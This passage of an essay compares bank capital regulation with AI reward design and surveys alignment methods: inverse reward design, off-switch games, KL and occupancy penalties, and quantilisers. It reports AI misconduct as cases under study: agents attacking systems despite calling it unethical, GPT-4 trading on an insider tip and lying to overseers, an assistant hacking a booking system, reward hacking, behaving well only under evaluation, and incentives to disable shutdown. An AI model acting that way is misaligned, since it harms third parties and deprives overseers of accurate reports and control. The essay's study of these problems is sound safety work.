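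Designers' biggest advantage over bank regulators is that they can copy an agent, test it in simulation and retrain it. Regulators cannot rerun a crisis, and crises are rare. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which the typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. If crisis years were independent, 20 years of data from one country would contain no crisis about 62 per cent of the time. A developer can put thousands of copies of an agent through an artificial crisis in a day. The developer can also apply Hennessy and Goodhart's procedure by observing the agent's response to each candidate reward instead of calculating it.

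That advantage depends on the quality of the simulation. Anthropic could repeat its pre-release checks as often as it liked, but they did not reveal the misconduct that its agents later showed. Copying an agent also spreads its errors. Two banks with similar risk models may sell at the same time, but they still have different managers and assets, whereas 1,000 copies of one agent share nearly all their weaknesses.

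### What fills the gaps in an agreement

Bank regulation and reward design both leave gaps, and human institutions usually help to fill them. An *incomplete contract* is an agreement that doesn't settle what each side should do in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't cover hurricanes or rotten peas. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, no court could verify some events, or they expect to renegotiate later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, so designers should treat a wrong reward as the normal case.

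"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot with a human worker, both rewarded for moving boxes across a room. A vase then appears in their path. The robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. The worker walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows that her employer may charge her for the damage or dismiss her, that other employers may hear of it, and that she would feel ashamed. Courts and shared norms have in effect added a term to her contract that tells her to avoid the vase.

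A rule against breaking vases would not be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. The boxes may contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the vase may be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want an agent to predict what the surrounding community would judge wrong, whatever its norms are, and to weigh that judgement against the action. They consider fines and lost business hard to apply to a machine, but see a closer parallel to guilt in a penalty that the agent applies to actions it expects people to condemn.

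The Hugging Face incident suggests that the second step is now the harder one. Agents wrote that the attack was unethical and still went ahead with it, so they could predict the judgement but did not give it enough weight. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a similar experiment from 2023, in which researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip about a stock. The model traded on the tip and lied to its overseers.

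Banks were subject to courts, supervisors and the pressure of professional reputation, and they still built up assets whose risk weights were too low. Most of this was legal, and few people condemned it before the losses came. Shared norms are therefore more likely to stop an AI agent from breaking into a company's computers than from exploiting a technical flaw in a measure, because people have no settled judgement about such flaws for the agent to predict.

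When only some parts of a job can be measured, Holmström and Milgrom, whose work Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite, recommend weaker incentives on those parts so that the rest doesn't suffer. Paying teachers a fixed salary, for instance, gives them less reason to neglect creative problem-solving for test practice. Designers of a self-driving car could similarly reward speed less if they can only roughly measure how well the car accommodates other drivers. Basel II did the opposite by letting a bank hold less capital when its own models showed less risk.

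### What regulators changed after 2008

Regulators have since reduced the benefit a bank can get from a low estimate of its own risk, partly through the international leverage ratio. India's version, which applies from April 2027, is 4 per cent for the most important banks and 3.5 per cent for the others, according to Mint's *RBI rolls out tighter capital adequacy norms for banks from April 2027*. In the earlier example, a bank with capital of 4 could hold 250 of top-rated tranches under the 8 per cent rule, but a leverage ratio of 3.5 per cent would limit it to about 114.

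Under these figures, the leverage ratio is the stricter rule for any portfolio with an average risk weight below about 44 per cent, and the risk-weighted rule is stricter above that level. Below it, a bank can still take more risk without holding more capital. Each rule therefore limits the gaming that the other would allow, but neither prevents a bank from looking for the riskiest assets within the range where it is the stricter rule.

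Countries differ in how they apply the leverage ratio. The Basel Committee finished its first round of country reviews in October 2026. cash.ch's *Schweiz erfüllt Regulierungsstandards für Bankenmindestkapital vollständig* reports that Switzerland, Australia, Japan and South Korea complied fully, while Canada and Britain were graded one level lower. In the United States, some small banks may choose to meet only a leverage ratio, and Walker (2026), in *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks*, reports that a rule change extended this option to 348 more. Yet Haldane and Madouros found that the leverage ratio did not predict failure among small American banks.

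A second reform, the *output floor*, limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its risk-weighted assets. If those assets come to 40 under the bank's models and 80 under the standard weights, a floor of 70 per cent means the bank must use 56 (70 per cent of 80). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) describes options for softening the floor in the European Union. Of these, making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the largest cut by 2033.

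American regulators want to go further and drop internal models from these calculations. The largest banks now calculate their ratios twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. Proposals from March 2026 would replace this with a single standardised calculation. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, the three proposals would also lower the largest banks' core capital requirements by up to an estimated 4.8 per cent. They would therefore remove a source of gaming but also some of the protection against losses.

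On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was still preparing to complete the rules. Until they are final, American banks continue to apply the flat 50 per cent weight to ordinary home mortgages. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* explains that the new weights would depend on the size of the loan relative to the home's value. This measures risk better, but it also makes the requirement depend on a valuation that a lender or borrower may be able to influence.

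Stress tests estimate how much capital a bank would lose in an imagined recession. They are the closest banking equivalent to testing an agent in conditions that its training did not cover. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to ask for public comment on its models and scenarios every year and to average the results over two years, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Publishing the models lets outsiders find errors, but it also shows banks which assets the models treat leniently. Banks could then adjust to the models, as people respond to a published formula in Hennessy and Goodhart's setting. Averaging makes capital requirements steadier but delays the effect of a sudden deterioration.

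Direct evidence of new gaming is limited. The clearest sign involves the extra capital that the world's most important banks must hold, based partly on their size. Banks can temporarily improve their figures around a reporting date, a practice called *window dressing*. The Basel Committee published final measures against it in October 2026 (Bank for International Settlements, *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework*, 2026). Regulators evidently consider the problem real, but the measures don't show how large it is.

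A bank can report a higher leverage ratio by reducing its assets on the day it calculates the ratio. For example, a bank with capital of 3.5 might hold assets of 100 for 89 days and reduce them to 90 on the last day of the quarter. Its leverage ratio would be 3.9 per cent on that day, but only 3.5 per cent based on its average assets for the quarter. Indian banks must meet the minimum ratio at all times but calculate their ratio at the end of each quarter, unless the central bank lets them use averages. The central bank also warns them about transactions that hide leverage, so it evidently expects some banks to try. An agent that can recognise an evaluation could similarly behave well only during the evaluation.

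For AI objectives, the reforms suggest using several graders with different weaknesses and requiring an agent to satisfy them all. Hennessy and Goodhart's model gives some support to a related approach, because averaging two equally demanding formulas with entirely different inputs halves what people spend on altering those inputs. But graders trained on the same human judgements may share blind spots, so an agent that fools one may fool the others. Banking cannot show how much protection such a combination gives, because the new rules have not yet faced a crisis as severe as that of 2008 and any improvement would partly reflect higher capital requirements.

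### AI agents inside the financial system

The comparison becomes literal when banks and regulators use AI themselves. Danielsson and Uthemann describe financial regulation as an incomplete contract, in which a supervisor tries to control risks that neither side can fully list. AI adds another incomplete contract on each side, between the institution and its AI. The supervisor sets rules for the bank, and the bank sets an objective for its agent. The agent may then satisfy both the rules and the objective in a way that neither the supervisor nor the bank wanted. For example, an agent told to maximise profit might manipulate a market even though nobody asked it to.

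They distinguish routine supervision from the prevention and management of crises. A supervisor who looks for fraud has plenty of data and clear rules, and most mistakes are small. In a global crisis, relevant data hardly exist, governments may change the law within days, and the parties disagree about what to achieve. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose judging each use of AI by six criteria:

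- whether it has enough data;
- whether the rules stay fixed;
- whether the objective is clear;
- who has the authority to decide;
- whether a person can be held responsible;
- how serious a mistake would be.

By these criteria, success at routine supervision is poor evidence that the same system could manage a crisis.

Regulators could test banks' AI systems on standard tasks, but Danielsson and Uthemann expect firms to optimise for those tasks, just as banks that later failed had reported adequate capital ratios. They suggest keeping some details of the tests vague, which makes it harder to prepare for a particular test but also harder for an honest firm to know what the regulator requires.

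Changing the rules after each exploit can take a long time. Danielsson and Uthemann recall EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships, which kept the rest of its fleet manoeuvrable. It won three times, and each victory led to new rules. The organisers eventually told its creator, Douglas Lenat, that he and his program were no longer welcome. A regulator could hardly ban such systems once banks depended on them for essential work.

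Banks and supervisors may also buy their systems from the same few companies. If a bank's system misses a danger, the supervisor's copy may miss it too. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities use different systems from the firms they supervise and consult several vendors on important questions. When those systems give different answers, officials still have to decide which one to rely on.

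## Treating the stated objective as evidence of the intended one

An agent trained on a reward function normally treats it as a complete definition of success. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers should expect their rewards to be incomplete. Designers can build the same expectation into the agent, so that it treats the stated reward as evidence of what they want and infers what else they might have meant.

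### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a designer picks a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. The reward is therefore good evidence of what she wants in those situations but weak evidence about anything she didn't consider.

In their model, a robot chooses routes across a map. The reward for a route is w · φ, where φ lists the route's features, such as the number of steps on grass, and w gives each feature a weight. The designer's true weights are w* and the weights she states are w̃. The robot assumes that she is more likely to state a reward if the resulting behaviour in the training environment, M̃, is good by her true weights:

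P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w* · φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average of the features that the robot collects in training when it follows w̃. The number β measures how reliably the designer chooses well, and at zero she chooses at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any weights w are the true ones:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to w before it saw the stated reward. Z(w) sums the exponential term over every reward the designer could have stated. This takes a lot of computation because the robot has to plan a route for each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z(w). In one version, they treat the stated reward as if the designer had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times.

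For example, suppose the training map offers two routes, one with 4 steps on grass and one with 8 steps on dirt. A step on dirt costs 1. The designer states that a step on grass costs 3, so the robot takes the dirt route. Her true cost for grass is either 1 or 3, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and that half the rewards she could have stated lead to each route. The probability that she would state a reward leading to the dirt route is then 88 per cent if grass really costs 3, but only 12 per cent if it costs 1. The robot can therefore be 88 per cent sure that the true cost is 3.

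Neither route crosses lava, because the training map has none. The likelihood of the stated reward is the same whether the penalty for stepping on lava is 1 or 100, so the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

Now suppose the robot is on a new map, where the direct route has 5 steps, one of them on lava, and a detour has 9 steps on dirt. A robot that takes the stated reward literally treats lava as an ordinary step, with a reward of −1, and takes the direct route. Uncertainty alone may not prevent this. If the robot gives a 1 per cent chance to lava having a reward of −100 and otherwise expects −1, the direct route's expected reward is −5.99, which is still better than the detour's −9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan cautiously. It draws a sample of weights from the posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. As long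 as the sample includes a reward of −100 for lava, the direct route's worst-case reward is −104, and the robot takes the detour.

They tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, cautious planning reliably kept it off the lava. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but on lava one gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass. The literal robot could mistake lava for the target, while the cautious one headed for a target that both sensors identified.

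A harder version had no feature for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each square. The researchers assigned rewards of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, then fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of these terrains. The fitted reward was arbitrary on lava, but the cautious robot still avoided it much better than the literal one. All the methods did considerably worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as the target before the robot reasoned about rewards. No human designers took part, so the experiments show only that the inference works when the designer behaves roughly as the model assumes.

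### What caution costs

In the example, the detour loses 9 points and the direct route loses 5.99 on average, so the cautious robot gives up about 3 points per trip if its beliefs are right. It also avoids unfamiliar things that would have been good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid just as it avoids lava.

How much caution limits the robot also depends on the reference point used to measure the worst case, which is needed because rewards are relative. If the starting position always counts as zero, a robot that is unsure about everything stays where it is. In a preliminary comparison, measuring rewards against average behaviour in training gave the best results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this worked because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they don't expect one reference point to suit every case. They see more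 promise in using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

### Learning the goal while acting

An *assistance game* makes such questions part of the task. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions. Only the person knows θ, which describes what she wants. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it after observing her actions. The robot gets no separate reward for asking or learning, but both help it earn the shared reward.

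*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the person also gains by teaching. In its example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and she makes what she likes best, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best strategy is to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes people always do what is immediately best for them would misread this signal.

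For years researchers could solve such games only when there were a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect block loses one. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. The researchers made the reward less noisy by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could give it a reason to stop the person from building. Their successful method trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search for good actions.

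With a simulated person, this assistant built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 per cent. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

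### When deferring is worthwhile

An agent that is unsure of its objective may also have a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot considers an action worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which stands for any way of bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. If she is rational, she allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

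E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −30. The table shows how the benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good. The last column assumes the person makes the wrong decision equally often for good and bad actions.

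| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 25% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 2.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.96 | 9.99 | 0.3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

For a normally distributed belief about U with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

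σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

The function π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which is steep if she reacts strongly to the action's value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive disappears if the robot's uncertainty is small compared with the person's tendency to err. This is sometimes desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not obey the toddler.

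Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then can't tell which action is worth proposing. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The result also assumes that there is no penalty for asking. In the second row of the table, a penalty of 0.3 per question would cancel the benefit. If the robot can learn about U in another way, it may prefer to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the agent's sources of information as well as on how well calibrated its beliefs are.

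Even a perfectly rational person may not be enough if the agent knows things that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent with code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

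| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the person's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. An agent that shares her interests therefore acts without asking her half the time. If the agent could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly in every case, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication, or giving the person more information, can make an agent defer less often.

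### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Inverse reward design assumes that the stated reward worked well in the training environment. In cases like CoastRunners it fails there too, and the designer can see this by watching the agent. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such observations to correct the stated reward instead of learning a new one from scratch. They write the true reward as

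r(s, a, s′) = r̃(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where r̃ is the stated reward and g a correction that a neural network learns. First they train an agent on the stated reward. A person then compares examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy and says which she prefers. The network adjusts g to fit her answers, the agent trains on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats.

Many corrections can fit the same answer. Suppose the stated reward gives 12 to cars that block a motorway ramp and 8 to ordinary driving, but the person prefers ordinary driving. Lowering the 12 by 5 or raising the 8 by 5 would correct the order. The method favours lowering the 12, because designers more often reward bad behaviour by accident than undervalue good behaviour. It also keeps g close to zero wherever the stated reward already ranks a pair correctly. Both biases weaken over time, so the person's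 answers can override them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato-watering tasks. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in each task, including learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction without the two preferences. After two rounds of corrections, it was well ahead in every task except traffic, where it tied with a method that learned from scratch. It also outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks, and it matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy was random. But in the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually worsened the results, as happens with other over-optimised reward models.

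A simulation generated the comparisons from the true reward, with random errors. Real people also make systematic errors, and the experiments do not measure how those would affect the repair. Each result is an average over only three runs.

A variant that deliberately explores uncertain behaviour has a guarantee. If total reward is a linear function of known features and the person's errors follow a standard formula, the variant's total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 times as many rounds, the total loss is about ten times as large, so the average loss per round is about a tenth of what it was. The guarantee does not cover the version tested, which leaves out the extra exploration because it is infeasible in complex tasks.

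A second theorem does concern that version, though under idealised conditions that include error-free comparisons of every possible pair. If the agent's policy is the same in two successive rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy, so it is no longer reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it. But the theorem does not show that the policy will ever stop changing, and an agent that only matches a poor reference policy may still perform poorly.

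### Wrong models of people

All these methods interpret people's behaviour using a model of how people make choices. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) points out that the standard models are far simpler than real human behaviour, and calculates how far behaviour can deviate from each model before the model leads to wrong conclusions about the reward.

If a robot has a wrong model of how people choose, more data can make it more confident in a false conclusion. Suppose it assumes that people choose the drink they prefer nine times out of ten. Its owner prefers tea but always takes coffee because it is on the nearer shelf. If the robot initially considers either preference equally likely, after ten mornings it puts the odds that she prefers coffee at about 3.5 billion to one, which leaves it almost no reason to ask her.

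One response is to learn the model of people from data. In the Minecraft study, simulated players trained only to maximise reward were a poor match for real ones. After three minutes, one had finished 79 per cent of a house, while real players had finished 25 per cent. A model that combined imitation of real players with planning had finished 26 per cent, and it produced the most useful assistants. The researchers needed only 18 recorded sessions with five people, but house building has a visible plan and quick results. Data on how people pursue aims that take years to work out would be much harder to collect.

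People's feedback can also mislead an agent because they don't see everything it does. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) imagines an assistant asked to book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system and replaces another guest's name with its user's, and the user, who sees only the reservation, approves. An agent could discount this approval if its model of the user included what the user could see, but the designer would then have to get that part of the model right as well.

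### When the prior excludes the truth

Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. The robot in the lava experiments considers only rewards that are weighted sums of its features, so all other rewards start at zero. If those features were the red, green and blue values of each square, there might be no weighted sum that penalised lava and treated the other terrains correctly. The robot would then choose among wrong rewards, and caution would help only if some of them penalised lava.

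The same fault affects obedience. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot whose model lacks a feature people care about obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. If a robot's model includes boxes and time but not vases, it may treat an order to stop as a mistake. The paper therefore recommends erring toward models with too many features. It also proposes a test for missing features. Under one common way of estimating a person's preferences, a robot with the right features should nearly always obey the person's first order. If the robot is inclined to disobey that order, it should suspect its model and be more obedient. The test catches a missing feature only if the feature affects that early decision.

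### Agents that have learned enough

As an agent learns what a person wants, its reason to defer to her disappears. Defenders of assistance games reply that it should, because an agent that really knows better than a fallible person would do harm by obeying her mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* agrees about the long term, since a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly. But an agent that is confident in a wrong model has the same incentive to ignore its off switch, and people most need the switch to work in that case.

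*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) therefore argues that shutdown should not depend on the designer having specified the prior and the reward without serious errors. It recommends a small, separate module that would override the rest of the system and whose code engineers could verify. The agent must also have a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove or ignore it, even when much else about the agent's design is wrong. The paper considers such a system feasible but does not present a working one. Getting the incentives right would be harder than verifying the module's code, because the incentives depend on the rest of the system, which may contain errors.

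Dragan, who co-wrote several of these papers, used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would not realise that people value a house of cards standing in it. Language models now contain such knowledge, she says, but developers have no dependable way to make it the target of training. Simply asking a model doesn't work well enough. When she asked one model for a yes or no with an explanation, it rejected a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy, but it accepted the plan when she asked only for a yes or no.

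Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in assistance games, with a second model playing the user. The assistant would have a reason to ask what the user meant, and it would not be rewarded for fooling the user, because another model or a set of hidden tests would score the result. But that scoring would also be a specified objective, and an assistant that learned to exploit the scoring would be rewarded for doing so.

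## Limiting how hard an objective is optimised

Developers who cannot correct an objective can still limit how far an agent pursues it. Marklund and colleagues prove that mild optimisation of a poor objective can do good even when maximising it would be catastrophic. The limit has to stop the agent before harm begins but leave it room to improve on what people already do.

### A penalty on actions

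The usual method is to penalise an agent for departing from a reference policy. Training then maximises

average proxy reward − λ × average KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In each situation, the KL divergence compares the probabilities that the new policy π and the reference policy π_ref give to the possible actions. The coefficient λ sets how much proxy reward the agent must gain to justify a given departure. If the agent makes only one choice, the best policy under this objective is

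π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(R̃(a)/λ),

where R̃(a) is the proxy reward for action a. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain flawed answer once for every 1,000 ordinary ones, and the proxy scores the flawed answer 3 points higher. With λ at 1, the trained agent gives the flawed answer about 2 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.3, it does so 96 per cent of the time. Raising λ to 10 makes the flaw almost as rare as it was before training, but a rare answer that really is 3 points better stays almost as rare too. The penalty treats both answers alike, because it depends only on how unusual they are.

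This penalty has a further weakness when an agent acts over many steps, because small changes in its actions can add up. Suppose the reference policy steps left or right with equal probability, and a new policy steps right 60 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, an agent following the new policy will typically be about 200 steps to the right of where it started, which is practically never reached under the reference policy.

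Laidlaw and colleagues show the same effect in the insulin-dosing task. The proxy counts the cost of insulin, so the agent learns to give slightly less of it each time. Its doses stay close to those of the reference policy, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum improvement in true reward.

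### A penalty on the states an agent reaches

Their alternative is to penalise differences in *occupancy*, the share of its time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. The agent maximises

average proxy reward − λ × √χ²,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancies. The theory suggests setting λ to σ̃√(1 − r²), where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. A more reliable proxy therefore needs a smaller penalty.

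The chi-squared divergence rises much more than the KL divergence when the new policy often visits situations that are rare under the reference policy. If the new policy spends 1,000 times as much time in some situation as the reference policy, each visit counts as 6.9 in the KL average and about 1,000 in the chi-squared average. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the policy that picked enormous errors once in 1,000 choices had a KL divergence of about 0.02 but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

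An agent's occupancy is hard to calculate directly. In Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell whether a given state and action came from the new policy or the reference policy. The algorithm uses the discriminator's output to estimate how much more often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action than the reference policy does, and lowers the reward accordingly. Training alternates between the discriminator and the agent.

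They compared it with the usual penalty in the five settings where unrestricted training on the proxy had led to reward hacking. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Setting | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
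| Chatbot | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The occupancy penalty made the largest difference in the insulin task, where it achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11 per cent. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same, so the small gain there comes from the chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

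These figures overstate how well all the methods would work in practice, because for each one the table uses the λ that produced the highest true reward. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ this way. Medians can also hide failures. When the researchers penalised the KL divergence between the states visited in the traffic task, the median was a respectable −1.34, but the standard deviation across runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone very badly.

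### Training against the worst plausible reward

Even with the right λ, ORPO trains the agent on one proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead considers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. An imaginary adversary picks whichever of these functions is worst for the agent's current policy, and the agent learns to do as well as possible under that choice.

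The adversary's best choice has a simple formula. Scale all rewards so that under the reference policy they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any reward that fits the correlation then consists of r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The agent's gain in proxy reward, G, is known, so the first part contributes rG. The adversary is free to choose the second part, and does the most damage by assigning low values where the new policy spends more time than the reference policy. The worst case is therefore

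rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

ORPO's penalty uses χ² where this formula has χ² − G², so ORPO also penalises the part of the agent's departure that follows the proxy itself. A little algebra shows that the formula is positive in exactly the same cases as the lower bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove. It therefore doesn't certify any additional policies as better than the reference, but it gives each policy's worst case exactly.

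The next table compares the two methods in standard deviations above the reference policy. The worst case covers only situations that the reference policy sometimes encounters, because the correlation gives no information about the others.

| Setting | ORPO, true reward | Max-min, true reward | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
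| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The max-min method had a better worst case than ORPO in all five settings, but ORPO achieved a higher true reward in three of them. In the tomato task, a version of ORPO with a better-trained discriminator had the best worst case of any method, at −1.1. Part of ORPO's weakness therefore came from an inaccurate estimate of where the agent spent its time.

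Every worst case in the table is below zero, which is a more serious problem. The rewards are scaled so that the reference policy scores zero under every reward the adversary could choose. An agent that solved the max-min problem perfectly could not score below zero, since it could copy the reference policy. The training evidently stopped well short of the solution, and none of these agents is guaranteed to do better than the reference.

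The results also depend heavily on r, which developers rarely know. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value because 0.3 to 0.4 worked well in the traffic and tomato tasks. But in the pandemic and insulin tasks, the agent did worse than the reference policy at every value up to 0.6. A low r should make an agent cautious, so these results look like failures of training rather than effects of caution. Liu and colleagues chose r by comparing worst cases, which doesn't require the true reward, and the agent beat the reference policy in every setting with the values they chose.

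A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out absurd rewards, and the adversary's weights show designers which features an agent could neglect. Under the worst such reward, the variant scored 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When Liu and colleagues allowed the reward to include features that training had left out, the worst-case scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee depended on the designer having listed every feature that matters.

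### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser* limits optimisation without needing to know a correlation. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a researcher at MIRI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The designer supplies a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of the trusted distribution.

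The bound on risk follows directly. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so when the agent restricts itself to them, it multiplies the probability of each by 1/q. All other actions get a probability of zero. Hence

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser picks a. The same inequality holds for any set of actions added together. If disastrous actions have a total probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution and q is 1/1000, the quantiliser takes one of them with a probability of at most 10⁻⁶/10⁻³, or one in a thousand. An agent that maximised the proxy would take one every time if it had the highest score.

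The same limit applies to expected harm, so a quantiliser with q at 1/10 causes at most ten times as much harm on average as sampling from the trusted distribution. Taylor proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy reward.

The choice of q trades score against risk. In the table below, proxy scores are normally distributed under the trusted distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy leaves out only a disaster that lowers the true score by 1,000 and has a one-in-a-million probability under that distribution.

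| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible probability of disaster | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0 |
| 1/10 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 |
| 1/100 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.6 |
| 1/1000 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 1/10,000 | 4.0 | 1 in 100 | −6.0 |

The possible harm from a disaster grows tenfold at each step while the score grows more and more slowly, so the guaranteed value peaks and then falls sharply.

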